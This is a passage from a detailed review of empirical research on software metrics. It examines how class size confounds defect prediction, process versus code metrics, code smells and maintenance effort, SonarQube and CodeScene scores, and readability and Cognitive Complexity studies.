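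| Metric | Rank correlation with LOC | Odds ratio, metric alone | Odds ratio, LOC held fixed | Odds ratio of LOC in the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 | 2.37 |
| RFC | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 | 2.80 |
| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 | 2.15 |
| CBO | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 1.90 |
| LCOM | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.86 |

The third metric comes from a different suite, by Lorenz and Kidd. Inheritance depth had no association with faults even when tested alone, and too few classes had subclasses to test number of children (NOC).

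About 40 per cent of the classes were faulty. For a class with that average risk, a WMC one standard deviation higher is associated with a 54 per cent risk when size is ignored and a 35 per cent risk when size is held fixed. The drop from 40 to 35 per cent could easily be due to chance. None of the five metrics was significantly associated with faults once LOC was in the model, whereas LOC was significant in all five models. The pattern was the same for the 159 classes where the researchers could also control for which programmer had written each class.

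The non-significant result does not show that WMC has no effect once size is held fixed. WMC and size correlate at 0.88, so the data contain few long classes with a low WMC or short classes with a high WMC, which are the classes needed to separate the two effects. The published coefficient and p-value for WMC imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 1.9 for the odds ratio with size held fixed, which includes both 1 (no effect) and the original estimate of 1.74. El Emam and colleagues checked that the correlation had not made their estimates unstable, but this does not rule out imprecise estimates.

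LOC was also a weak predictor. None of the models scored above 0.071 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. El Emam and colleagues also reanalysed another team's data on 32 C++ classes from a real-time system. In that data, six design metrics, including the number of states and events a class handles, remained associated with defects after controlling for LOC. They concluded that researchers should always control for size, and said that their results on the metrics were not definitive.

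### Confounder or intermediate step

The dispute that followed was about what it means to hold size fixed. El Emam and colleagues explain the danger with invented figures for 220 classes:

| Classes | High coupling: faulty / not faulty | Low coupling: faulty / not faulty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91 / 19 | 19 / 91 | 22.9 |
| Large only | 90 / 9 | 10 / 1 | 1 |
| Small only | 1 / 10 | 9 / 90 | 1 |

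When classes of all sizes are compared, highly coupled ones appear far more fault-prone, but this difference disappears among classes of similar size. El Emam and colleagues call size a confounder, meaning that it raises both coupling and faults and so creates an association between them. For example, a class that has to do a lot will probably be long and have many links to other classes. If its length causes the faults, removing links without shortening the class will prevent none of them.

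Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder must causally precede the metric under test. A designer can often count the methods and links of a class before anyone has written its code. On this view, LOC is an intermediate step between coupling and faults. More links require more code to set up and use them, which makes the class longer, and people make more mistakes in longer classes. Coupling would then cause faults by making classes longer. Holding length fixed would hide this effect, and the odds ratio would fall to 1, as in the table.

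The counts would be the same under either explanation, so analyzing them cannot show which is correct. An experiment could test this by having programmers reduce the coupling of some classes and let their length change freely. Faults should then fall if length is an intermediate step, and stay the same if it is only a confounder.

Evanco's argument is convincing for WMC, because the lines of a class are mostly the bodies of its methods. It is weaker as a general rule, because the order in which people can measure two things need not match their causal order. How much work a class has to do is often settled before anyone chooses its methods or writes its code, and LOC may be a rough measure of that work. The objection shows that researchers can't assume size is a confounder, but it doesn't show that size never is one.

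Evanco also warned that adding size can produce a badly specified model. LOC is roughly the number of methods times their average length, so with LOC held fixed, a class can have more methods only if they are shorter on average. The coefficient for the number of methods then compares classes that have many short methods with classes that have a few long ones, and no longer shows whether classes with more methods have more faults.

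The dispute matters a great deal to anyone who wants to prevent faults by lowering a metric, but little to a team that only wants to find risky classes.

Later studies differ on the effect of size. After controlling for size in industrial C++ and Java software, Subramanyam and Krishnan (2003) reported that some of the six metrics were still associated with defects, and that the effects differed between the two languages. Zhou and colleagues (2014) found a size effect for most class metrics in six open-source systems. They also found that models usually predicted better after regression removed the part of each metric explained by size.

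Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, criticise the statistics in this line of work. The method of El Emam and colleagues tests a series of links in a causal chain and has little power to detect an indirect effect. Zhou and colleagues used the Sobel test, which multiplies how strongly the metric predicts size by how strongly size predicts defects, and assumes that the product follows a normal distribution, which it usually doesn't. Tahir and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the observed classes, allowing repeats, and recalculates the product for each sample. The spread of the results measures the estimate's uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution.

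Tahir and colleagues applied it to 23 systems and seven metrics, and predicted both the number of defects and whether a class had any. An indirect effect through size appeared consistently only for coupling (CBO). For the other metrics, it was significant in only some systems. They also tested whether a metric predicts defects more strongly in classes of one size than another (moderation), and found signs of this for fan-out, a count of outgoing links. The near-total disappearance that El Emam and colleagues saw therefore doesn't occur in every system, so a team has to check its own code. But Tahir and colleagues treat confounding and an indirect effect as the same thing, so their results leave Evanco's causal question open.

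Some published rankings of metrics depend on the order in which the metrics were entered into the model. In the statistical language R, the default analysis of a logistic regression credits the first metric in the formula with any explanatory power it shares with later ones. Listing complexity before size can therefore make complexity look important, and swapping them may make size look important instead. *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on Defect Models* (Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Hassan, 2018) examined 15 defect data sets and found that correlated metrics made the top-ranked metric inconsistent under all nine methods of interpretation tested. Removing the overlapping metrics lowered predictive performance by less than five percentage points, which suggests they carried little separate information. The paper cites a survey in which as many as 63 per cent of defect studies from 2000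 to 2011 had not dealt with correlated metrics.

RFC has some recent support from an unusual kind of software, open-source applications that call language models. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 metrics of 118 components with signs of maintenance trouble in the version history, such as repeated bug fixes. With size held fixed, the average correlation with these signs was only 0.06 for cyclomatic complexity but 0.30 for RFC. On 20 components from six new repositories, however, the traditional metrics again lost their predictive power.

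### Change history

All the metrics so far come from the text of the program. Process metrics come from a file's development history, such as how many times developers changed it, how many people worked on it and how many lines they added. Early comparisons had conflicting results. Moser and colleagues found that process metrics predicted defects better in Eclipse, a programming environment, while Menzies and colleagues considered code metrics very effective. Arisholm and colleagues found little difference until they took into account the effort of inspecting the code.

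Rahman and Devanbu (2013), in *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better*, ran a larger test on 85 releases of 12 open-source Java projects. They used 14 process metrics and 54 code metrics, including line counts, complexity and class structure. They trained each model on one release and predicted which files would be defective in the next, as a real team would have to. In most earlier studies, researchers had trained models on a random part of the data and tested them on the rest.

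Rahman and Devanbu found that process metrics predicted defects better than code metrics with all four learning methods they tried. Models that used only code metrics had a respectable AUC of around 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5. Adding size, or even all 54 code metrics, to the process metrics did not significantly improve the predictions. Code metrics also lost more of their accuracy than process metrics did when Rahman and Devanbu trained a model on one project and applied it to another.

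Their explanation is that code metrics hardly change. The typical code metric had a rank correlation of about 0.96 between one release and the next, while the median for process metrics was below 0.5. A file that was long and complex last year is usually still long and complex, so a model trained on code metrics keeps predicting defects in the same files. But defects tend to move as developers start working on other parts of the system. Replacing a safe string-copying function with an unsafe one leaves most code metrics unchanged, but the edit appears in the file's history.

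To test the explanation, Rahman and Devanbu divided the process metrics by how fast they change. Models built on five slow-changing metrics, such as the experience of a file's main author, had an AUC of about 0.8, the same as models built on code metrics. Models built on fast-changing metrics, such as recently added lines and recent commits, had a median AUC above 0.9. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because experience and recent activity also differ in other ways.

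Majumder, Mody and Menzies (2020), in *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics*, repeated the comparison on 722,471 commits from 700 GitHub projects and found a much wider gap. The best models with process metrics had a median AUC of 0.95 and found 98 per cent of the defective cases. With code metrics, the median AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, and the models found 44 per cent of the defective cases. The ranking of individual metrics changed greatly when the researchers moved from a handful of projects to hundreds, and they advise against trusting a small study's claim that one metric matters most.

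The size of that gap should be treated with caution because one of the process metrics Majumder and colleagues used is the number of lines in a file before the change, so their process models had information about size as well as history. This kind of research also risks circularity. A bug fix is itself a change, so if a study counts changes and fixes over the same period, some of the changes it counts are the repairs that the model is supposed to predict. Madeyski and Jureczko (2015) found that adding the number of modified lines to a set of code metrics gave significantly better predictions, but the effect was very small.

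### Ranking files by size alone

A new project has no defect record to train on, so many researchers have tried to train models on other projects and transfer them. *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (Zhou et al., 2018) compared the published results of these models with two rules that need no training. ManualDown treats the largest modules as the most likely to be defective, and ManualUp the smallest. The comparison used the same public data sets and performance measures as the original studies, which numbered 72 according to Xu and colleagues. The two rules matched or beat most of the models, including many of the newest. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (Chen et al., 2019) similarly found that five methods for transferring models between projects with different sets of metrics did not significantly outperform some of the simple rules on two measures that ignore inspection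 effort.

ManualDown and ManualUp are opposite rules, but both can do well because some scores count files and others count lines. Suppose a project has one file of 1,000 lines with three defects, and ten files of 100 lines, six of which have one defect each. The large file is certain to be defective, while each small one has a 60 per cent chance, so a score that counts files favours ManualDown. But if the team has time to read only 1,000 lines, it would find three defects in the large file or six in the small ones, so a score that counts lines favours ManualUp.

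Real projects can behave like this example. Rahman and Devanbu found that code metrics were good at identifying files that were defective in release after release, but these files were larger and had fewer defects per line than files that had only just become defective. This is why models using code metrics looked adequate on AUC but did little better than chance when measured by how many defects a team would find by inspecting the top 20 per cent of the lines. Process metrics did significantly better on that measure too.

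Line count only approximates effort. The team in the example has to open ten files under ManualUp, and four of them are clean. Reading ten unfamiliar files may well take longer than reading one file of the same total length, and developers who keep finding no defects may stop trusting the ranking.

Accounting for costs can change whether defect prediction is worth using. *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) compared 26 approaches by cost and found that treating every file as defective was better on average than using them. That policy wastes a lot of inspection but misses no defective files, so it does well when a missed defect costs much more than a review.

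Many elaborate models did worse than ManualDown, but its own performance was weak, so its success is not evidence that file length predicts defects accurately.

### Which predictors have the strongest record

Two large reviews covered the field before most of these comparisons appeared. Hall and colleagues (2012) collected 208 studies from 2000 to 2010, but only 36 described their methods and data in enough detail for a synthesis. The models that did well tended to use simple techniques, such as logistic regression, and to combine several kinds of predictor. Radjenović and colleagues (2013) reviewed 106 studies of the metrics. Class and process metrics had reportedly done better than traditional size and complexity metrics, and process metrics seemed best at predicting defects that appear after release.

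That review's favorable results for class metrics are hard to reconcile with those of El Emam and colleagues. The results differ partly because a review depends on what the original studies reported, and many of those studies tested class metrics without controlling for size. A class metric can also predict defects well in practice because it reflects size along with something else.

The evidence most clearly favours recent change history, meaning how much and how often a file has changed lately and how many developers changed it. Among static metrics, LOC has the strongest support, since more elaborate metrics often predict defects no better. Coupling and response set sometimes add information beyond size, but not reliably enough for a team to assume they will in a new project. Inheritance depth has the weakest support of the six, because its association with faults has been positive in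 one system, negative in another and absent in a third.

The best predictors rely on change history, so they are of no use for a program that a language model has just written from a prompt. Such a program has no past bug fixes, no second developer and no record of which files usually change together. Its number of deleted lines is zero, and its number of added lines equals its LOC. When a model edits an existing project, a team can use the history of the old files to decide which edits deserve a closer look. But two candidate edits to the same file share the same history, so the team can't use it to tell which is better.

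## Code smells, composite scores and maintenance effort

A program with no known defects can still take a lot of effort to change. Developers who want to predict that effort often use code smells, or tools that combine smells and other metrics into one score per file. Researchers need a record of maintenance effort to test these predictions, but few of them know how many hours developers spent.

### How researchers measure effort

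Suppose a developer takes two days to find out why the cinema's website overcharges students, then fixes the fault by editing one line. A study that times developers would record two days, one that measures churn (lines added, deleted or modified) would record one line, and one that counts how often a file changes would record one change. An issue tracker would show how long the bug report was in progress, including nights, weekends and time spent on other work.

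In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013) timed developers with a plug-in for the Eclipse programming environment, which let them compare some of these measures with time spent. Across 375 cases in which a developer modified an existing file, time spent had a rank correlation of 0.59 with revised lines and 0.47 with the number of changes. An earlier study by El Emam of 98 bug repairs found a correlation of only 0.36 for revised lines. Bug repairs may involve fewer changed lines per hour than other work, which would make revised lines an especially poor measure of debugging effort.

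Issue-tracker data can also misstate the time spent on each file. *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) measured the time between the commits (saved sets of changes) that resolved an issue, and assigned the full time to every file in the commit. A file that took five minutes to edit can therefore be assigned the same time as one that took all week.

### Smells in four equivalent systems

Suppose someone adds this method to the cinema's `Booking` class:

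```python
def label(self):
    return f"{self.film.title} ({self.film.rating}), {self.film.minutes} min"
```

The method uses three pieces of data from `Film` and nothing from `Booking` except the link to the film. Programmers call this smell Feature Envy, and the usual remedy is to move the method to `Film`. Other well-known smells include the God Class, which does too much of a system's work, Shotgun Surgery, where one change requires small edits in many places, and Refused Bequest, where a class does not need everything it inherits.

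Tools often find smells by applying thresholds to metrics. For example, a tool may flag a class as a God Class if the class has a high weighted method count, low cohesion and heavy use of other classes' data. Longer files are more likely to cross such thresholds. In the systems that Sjøberg and colleagues studied, files with at least one smell were on average twice as long as files with none.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether smells are harmful. Olbrich and colleagues found in 2009 that God Classes changed more often than other classes, and in 2010 that they changed less often and had fewer defects. Abbes and colleagues found that neither a God Class nor a God Method (an oversized method that does most of its class's work) had an effect on its own, but when code contained both, people took longer to answer questions about it and got more of them wrong.

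Sjøberg and colleagues tested this on four web-based information systems that different contractors had built to the same specification, mostly in Java. After two years of use, all four needed work because the underlying platform had changed. The researchers hired six professional developers, who each carried out three tasks on one system and then repeated them on a second. Two tasks adapted the system to the new platform, and the third added a reporting function that users had asked for. Before the work began, the researchers used two tools to detect 12 kinds of smell in the code.

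They then used regression to explain how long each developer spent on each file. Every model controlled for differences between developers, between systems, and between a developer's first and second rounds. Adjusted R² penalizes extra predictors.

| Added to the model | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| 12 smells | 0.36 |
| File size | 0.38 |
| 12 smells and file size | 0.42 |
| File size and number of changes | 0.58 |
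| 12 smells, file size and number of changes | 0.58 |

Without adjustment for size, files with Feature Envy or a God Class took significantly longer to maintain. But file size alone fitted the data slightly better than all 12 smells together. Once the model included size and the number of changes, adding the smells did not improve its fit at all. No smell was then significantly associated with more time, and Refused Bequest was associated with less.

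The adjustment for changes is questionable because it counts how many times developers saved a new version of the file during the same tasks. If Feature Envy makes a developer need several attempts, those attempts are part of its effect, and holding their number fixed leaves them out of the estimate. Evanco objected to holding class size fixed for a similar reason. Adjusting for size alone avoids this problem, though it may still hide any harm that a smell does by making a file longer. With that adjustment, the estimate for Feature Envy falls by about half, with a p-value of 0.041. This is weak evidence, since 12 independent tests of harmless smells would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 almost half the time. The apparent benefit of Refused Bequest, at p = 0.009, would not be significant after a standard correction for 12 tests either.

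The study was also too small to show much about rare smells. The four systems had only 11 God Classes in total, and the estimated effect of a God Class stayed positive but imprecise after every adjustment. These were the first major changes to the systems, so any harm that builds up over years would not have appeared yet. A smell in one file may also slow down work in another, which a file-by-file analysis would miss. *Increasing, not Diminishing* (Borg, Pruvost and colleagues, 2024) reports that Soh and colleagues reanalysed the data by type of activity and found that smells did more harm than file size while developers were editing and navigating code.

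*Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling* (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the effect of code smells on directly measured effort was still inconsistent after allowing for confounders.

### Whole systems compared

Teams usually care about the effort needed to maintain a whole system. *Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) compared the same four systems using the Maintainability Index, several structural metrics, two code smells and size. The metrics were not consistent with one another, and only system size and low cohesion were strongly associated with more maintenance effort.

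Any ranking of four systems is fragile, as the 2013 paper's figures show:

| System | Total LOC | LOC per file | Average hours | Hours adjusted for round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10,440 | 180 | 16 | 17 |
| D | 11,303 | 89 | 19 | 28 |
| A | 15,943 | 149 | 22 | 24 |
| B | 30,429 | 189 | 31 | 39 |

The systems rank in the same order by average hours as by total LOC. But developers were about 40 per cent faster in their second round, and some systems had more second-round developers than others. When the hours are adjusted for this, A and D swap places.

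Systems C and D are nearly the same size, but D's files are half as long and D took 11 hours more to maintain. The comparison illustrates how a team could split its longest files, improve every file's score and still make the system harder to maintain. It doesn't establish that longer files are better, because C and D differ in other ways too. The 2012 paper gives a similar warning and advises teams to check local improvements against the whole system.

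### What version histories add

Timing developers is expensive, and Sjøberg and colleagues paid about €50,000 for six of them. *Revisiting the Debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) instead used the change histories of 733,577 Java methods from 47 open-source projects. It measured effort by how much each method changed in its first two years, in revisions, lines changed, lines added and edit distance (the number of characters added, deleted or replaced).

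For each project, the researchers first predicted change from LOC alone, then added one metric and checked whether the prediction improved significantly. All seven metrics they tried improved it: cyclomatic complexity, a variant that also counts the variables in each condition, nesting depth, variation in indentation, fan-out (here, calls to other methods), a readability score, and the Maintainability Index. The readability score, for example, improved the fit for revisions by at least 10 per cent in more than 80 per cent of the projects. This is a relative gain, so 10 per cent would raise R² from 0.20 to 0.22.

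The Maintainability Index did best, but part of its advantage may again come from size. The index includes the logarithm of LOC, which can fit a curved relationship between size and change that LOC itself does not capture.

Some of the metrics stopped helping in methods of more than 32 lines. The readability score is similarly low for nearly all long methods, so it cannot separate them. Nesting depth has the same weakness, because a method with one triple-nested loop and a method with two both score 3. Fan-out and the two complexity counts keep rising as a method grows, and they remained much more useful. Nesting depth and indentation had predicted edit distance particularly well across methods of all sizes, but partly because edit distance counts the spaces at the start of each line, and deeply nested lines have more of them.

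Chowdhury, Uddin and Holmes studied 49 projects in a companion paper, *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022), and found that longer methods changed more in every project, although length was less closely related to bug fixes. They recommend keeping methods to 24 lines or fewer. They also found that long methods usually needed more maintenance than code that developers had divided into shorter helper methods.

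*Revisiting Inter-Class Maintainability Indicators* (Gregor, Schnappinger and Pretschner, 2023), a study from the Technical University of Munich, is much less encouraging. It tested 12 metrics, covering inheritance, coupling, duplicated code and lines of code, on the large open-source Java systems Artemis, RxJava and Spring Framework. The researchers used issue-tracker labels to identify maintenance tasks, measured the affected classes just before each task, and counted the lines that developers revised.

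None of the metrics, including LOC, correlated consistently with effort. Over Spring Framework's whole history, classes whose methods many other classes use tended to need fewer revised lines per bug fix, with a correlation of −0.45. The correlation was only −0.12 in RxJava and −0.08 in Artemis. When the researchers divided the histories into three-month periods, the metrics correlated positively with effort in some periods and negatively in others. For one coupling metric in Spring Framework, the correlation ranged from −1 to +1.

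Some of this instability is probably due to chance. A rank correlation of exactly 1 or −1 means two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed, which rarely happens with more than a handful of data points. But the correlations over whole histories, which use far more data, also differed between projects and between bug fixes and other tasks.

The Munich results can be reconciled with those of Chowdhury and colleagues because the two studies measured change differently. Chowdhury and colleagues added up every change over two years, so frequently changed methods had high totals. Gregor and colleagues counted the lines revised in each task, regardless of how often tasks came up. Neither study recorded hours worked. A long method may need many small changes, so a team could use these metrics to guess where changes will happen, but has much less reason to trust them to estimate the size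 of the next change.

### SonarQube's debt ratio

Composite scores combine many such signals into one rating. SonarQube, a widely used code analysis tool, estimates how long a developer would need to repair each rule violation in a file. It divides the total by an estimate of how long the whole file took to write:

```
debt ratio = total repair time / (0.06 days × LOC)
```

With an eight-hour day, 0.06 days per line is about half an hour. A file gets an A if the ratio is at most 5 per cent, a B up to 10, a C up to 20, a D up to 50 and an E above that.

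Borg and colleagues describe a five-line Java class that experts considered maintainable but SonarQube graded D. The class had three violations, one of them an empty constructor. SonarQube estimated that the violations would take 35 minutes to repair and that five lines would take about 150 minutes to write, and it based the grade on the ratio of the two, 23 per cent. A 500-line file with the same three violations would have a ratio of 0.2 per cent and could accumulate more than 12 hours of repairs before losing its A.

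Dividing estimated repair time by LOC is meant to stop the tool from marking down every large file, but it makes trivial violations in tiny files look serious. On the 304 files in the benchmark, the ratio had an AUC of only 0.60, little better than guessing, while repair time alone scored 0.86. However, Lenarduzzi and colleagues found that SonarQube generally overestimates repair times.

### Code Health and the expert ratings

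CodeScene's proprietary score, Code Health, runs from 10 (best) to 1 (worst). The company's tool calculates it from the number and severity of code smells, such as God Classes, God Methods and duplicated code. For Java, it checks for 25 kinds of smell. Files that score 9 or more are "healthy", those below 4 are on "alert", and the rest get a "warning". In 2022 the threshold for healthy files was 8. CodeScene's staff set the original thresholds using code examples they had scored by hand.

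The expert ratings in the benchmark come from the Maintainability Dataset, which Schnappinger and colleagues published in 2020. Seventy professional developers made about 2,000 assessments of Java files, grading each on a four-point scale for readability, understandability, complexity, modularity and overall maintainability. Borg and colleagues counted a file as maintainable if the majority opinion put it in the upper half of the overall scale. That left 22 per cent of the 304 files, or about 67, as unmaintainable. The published rates give roughly these counts:

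| Rule for flagging a file | Unmaintainable files found | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Health below 9 | 52 | 6 | 0.95 |
| More than 275 lines of code | 48 | 7 | 0.95 |
| Maintainability Index below 20 | 37 | 20 | 0.89 |
| SonarQube debt ratio above 5 per cent | 8 | 65 | 0.60 |

Code Health flagged about four more unmaintainable files than the line count did, with one fewer false alarm. The 275-line limit came from earlier work on the same dataset, which gives the line count an advantage in the first two columns. The two had the same AUC, which does not depend on any limit. A machine-learning model that other researchers trained on these ratings had an only slightly higher AUC, 0.97.

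The experts disagreed substantially about 17 per cent of the files, and the average expert agreed with the consensus in 70 per cent of cases. Borg and colleagues conclude that Code Health outperforms the average human expert, but by the same standard, so does counting lines. Both are closer to the consensus than a typical expert is. The dataset contains no maintenance times, so it cannot show whether either measure predicts how long a change will take better than an expert does.

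Code Health has the practical advantage of listing the smells behind a low score. A developer told only that a file has 400 lines knows to split it up, but not where to start.

### Fifteen times more defects

CodeScene's best-known claim comes from Tornhill and Borg, who analysed 30,737 files from 39 of its customers' codebases. Healthy files averaged 0.25 reported defects over six to twelve months, files with a warning averaged 0.94, and files on alert averaged 3.70, about 15 times as many as healthy files. Resolving an issue also took 124 per cent longer in alert files. Tornhill founded CodeScene and is the main developer of Code Health. Borg worked at a Swedish research institute and Lund University at the time, and now leads CodeScene's research.

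The paper reports defects per file without controlling for file size, and large files tend to have both more smells and more defects. If alert files were 15 times as long as healthy ones, the two groups would have the same number of defects per line. Length may well explain much of the difference, but the published averages are not enough to determine how much. The comparison also does not account for how often developers changed each file, which predicts defects better than most static metrics do.

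Tornhill and Borg compared Code Health with LOC for a different outcome, issue resolution time, which had a correlation of −0.58 with Code Health but only 0.13 with LOC. They measured LOC as the number of lines added, not file length, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of file size even on resolution time.

The follow-up, *Increasing, not Diminishing*, used 46,211 files from 79 projects, including the original 39. Code Health accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in defects and less than 1 per cent of the variation in development time. The 4 per cent figure is compatible with a 15-fold difference in defects because very few files are on alert. In the first study, alert files made up about 1 per cent of files and had roughly 12 per cent of the defects, while healthy files had more than 60 per cent.

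The figure for development time is harder to explain, since a correlation of −0.58 would normally account for about a third of the variation. Some of the gap may arise because the first study used average times per issue and the second used total times per file. If the first correlation was between averages for groups of files, averaging would also have hidden most of the variation, as it did in Basili and Perricone's five groups of modules.

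The follow-up acknowledges that its data lack some key confounders. It also uses each file's Code Health score from the file's most recent commit, after developers had fixed many of the defects in the count. Hurried fixes may have made the code worse, so some files could have low scores because they had many defects.

CodeScene now combines Code Health with change history in a measure called technical debt friction, which is high where developers often change unhealthy code. Tverdal, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Friction for Maintenance Prioritization*, showed the results to ten developers, architects and managers responsible for three industrial products. Two of the paper's six authors work for CodeScene. The practitioners often recognised the flagged files as troublesome, and in several cases their teams later worked on them. But the interviewers showed them the tool's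 warnings before asking whether they agreed, which may have influenced their answers. The practitioners also considered some flagged files unimportant, such as test code and files that had changed a lot but only briefly.

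## Readability scores and human comprehension

Developers have to understand a program before they can change it. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) cites estimates that professionals spend more than half their time understanding code. Maintenance hours include editing and testing as well as reading, so some researchers study comprehension separately by giving people short pieces of code, or snippets, and recording how well they understand them.

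### Four ways to test understanding

Researchers may ask a participant to work out what a snippet prints, answer questions about it, fill in missing parts or find a bug. They then record how long the participant took, how many answers were right, how easy the participant found the code, or physical signals such as brain activity.

Reading time, correct answers and readers' ratings can give different results for the same snippet. A careful reader spends longer on difficult code and still answers correctly, so the difficulty shows in the time. If researchers fix the time, it shows in the answers instead. Ratings depend on the reader's own impression, which may be wrong. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019), participants claimed to understand the code in about 69 per cent of cases, but in nearly three in ten of those cases they got at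 least two of three questions wrong.

Code can also be easy to read but hard to understand. In the `Booking` class, the line `self.seat = hall.next_free()` has clear names, but a reader has to look up `next_free` to learn what happens when the hall is full.

### Cognitive Complexity

Cyclomatic complexity ignores nesting, so SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 to better reflect how hard code is to follow. It adds 1 for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a condition or a loop, and another 1 for each level of nesting around that break. A run of the same logical operator, as in `a and b and c`, adds 1 in total. So does a switch statement, however many cases it has.

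These two functions give the same answer:

```python
def can_book(film, customer, hall):
    if film.showing:                        # +1
        if customer.age >= film.min_age:    # +2
            if hall.free_seats > 0:         # +3
                return True
    return False
```

```python
def can_book(film, customer, hall):
    if not film.showing:                    # +1
        return False
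    if customer.age < film.min_age:         # +1
        return False
    if hall.free_seats == 0:                # +1
        return False
    return True
```

The nested and flat versions of `can_book` each have three conditions, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but the nested version has a Cognitive Complexity of 6 and the flat one has 3. *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023) reports the same Cognitive Complexity scores, 6 and 3, for a nested and a flat arrangement of an `if` and two loops. The flat version of `can_book` is two lines longer, so the nested one scores better on line count and the Maintainability Index.

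SonarSource first evaluated the metric by checking whether the teams behind 22 open-source projects fixed the code it flagged, and reported an acceptance rate of 77 per cent. But a developer may fix a warning just to get rid of it, so the acceptance rate doesn't show that the flagged code was hard to understand.

### Ten experiments pooled

Better evidence comes from a test of Cognitive Complexity that Wyrich and colleagues describe. Muñoz Barón and colleagues ran the test on data from ten experiments, with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 code snippets. For each experiment, they averaged the results for each snippet and correlated the averages with the metric. They then pooled the correlations.

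| Measure | Experiments | Snippets | Expected sign | Range | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | + | −0.03 to 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Rating of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | − | −0.57 to −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | − | −0.52 to 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | − | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.00 |

The weak correlation with correct answers is what one would expect if readers slow down until they are sure.

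The correlation with time is the strongest result, but the analysis did not control for code length, which may account for part of the 0.54. The snippets were also mostly simple. Only two of the experiments included any scoring above 15, the point at which SonarQube starts to warn about a function.

Lavazza and colleagues compared Cognitive Complexity with older metrics by having three master's students repair faults in 32 Java methods from two open-source programs. The repairs were trivial once a student had found the fault, so the time taken mostly reflected how hard the method was to understand. When the researchers trained models to predict this time from a single metric, the average error was 7.6 minutes with cyclomatic complexity, 8.7 with lines of code and 8.8 with Cognitive Complexity. None is much better than always guessing the average of 28 minutes, which would have been off by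 roughly 9 minutes, judging by the spread of the times. Combining up to four metrics did not help. Three students are too few to rank the metrics, but the study provides no evidence that Cognitive Complexity's nesting penalty improves predictions.

### 121 metrics and 63 readers

Scalabrino and colleagues tested many more metrics, 121 in total. Of these, 105 described the code, 11 its documentation, and 5 the reader's experience or the popularity of the libraries used. The study asked 63 people, mostly bachelor's students but including 13 professional developers, to read up to eight Java methods each. The 50 methods came from ten real systems, and participants could look up the surrounding code and search the web. Those who said they understood a method then answered three questions about it, on the meaning of a name, the purpose of a call within the system, and the purpose of an outside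 component. This gave 444 evaluations to compare with the metrics.

Dropping near-duplicates reduced the 121 metrics to 73. Of these, 51 had no correlation above 0.1 with any measure of understanding, and the strongest correlation for any metric was about 0.16. Only one metric had a correlation above 0.1 with reading time. Cognitive Complexity was not among the original 121.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues included the same 50 methods, yet their overall result is much more favourable. One reason is that they averaged the evaluations of each method, which removes the differences between readers. Scalabrino and colleagues kept every evaluation separate and found that understanding varied slightly more between readers of one method than between methods read by one person. A metric computed from the code has the same value for every reader, so it can't account for differences between readers. The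 choice of methods also matters, because all 50 had between 30 and 70 lines, not counting blanks and comments, which weakens any metric that depends mainly on size.

Trockman and colleagues found a stronger link to comprehension by combining metrics. In a 2018 paper for the Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR), they reanalysed the first 324 evaluations using LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors of little value. Scalabrino and colleagues report that the resulting model had an AUC of 0.64 for predicting whether a participant would answer at least two of the three questions correctly.

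On the full data, Scalabrino and colleagues raised this to 0.72, but their best model was still wrong a third of the time. Their predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes, when the average time was under two and a half. The 0.72 may also be too high, because they tested each model on one evaluation after training it on the other 443, which included about eight evaluations of the same method by other people. A model could learn how hard that method was without learning what makes a new method hard. Some of the combined models also used the participant's years of Java experience, which a tool can't find in the source code.

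### Inside the scanner

The brain data in the pooled analysis came from an experiment by Peitek and colleagues. Sixteen students worked out the output of 12 code snippets in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Some brain regions become less active when people concentrate, so a larger drop suggests harder thinking. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that concentration tended to rise with Halstead values and fall with cyclomatic complexity, while lines of code had the weakest correlations. But with only 12 snippets, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be distinguishable from chance.

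Peitek and colleagues later scanned 19 people and examined 41 metrics. This time they found that the effort of reading code was linked to its length and to the number of different tokens in it. Neither experiment is large enough to settle whether length matters more than structure.

### Models trained on readers' ratings

A learned readability model finds the features of code that predict people's ratings, whereas the metrics so far rest on someone's theory of what makes code hard. Buse and Weimer built the first such model. They asked 120 computer science students to rate 100 short Java snippets from 1 to 5, used the average ratings to label each snippet readable or unreadable, and trained a classifier on 25 features, including line length, indentation, blank lines, comments and the number of loops. The classifier matched the label for 80 per cent of the snippets, and its scores had a correlation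 of 0.63 with the average ratings.

The most important feature was the length of the longest line. That feature would count against the five-line version of `f`, whose squeezed layout improved its Maintainability Index.

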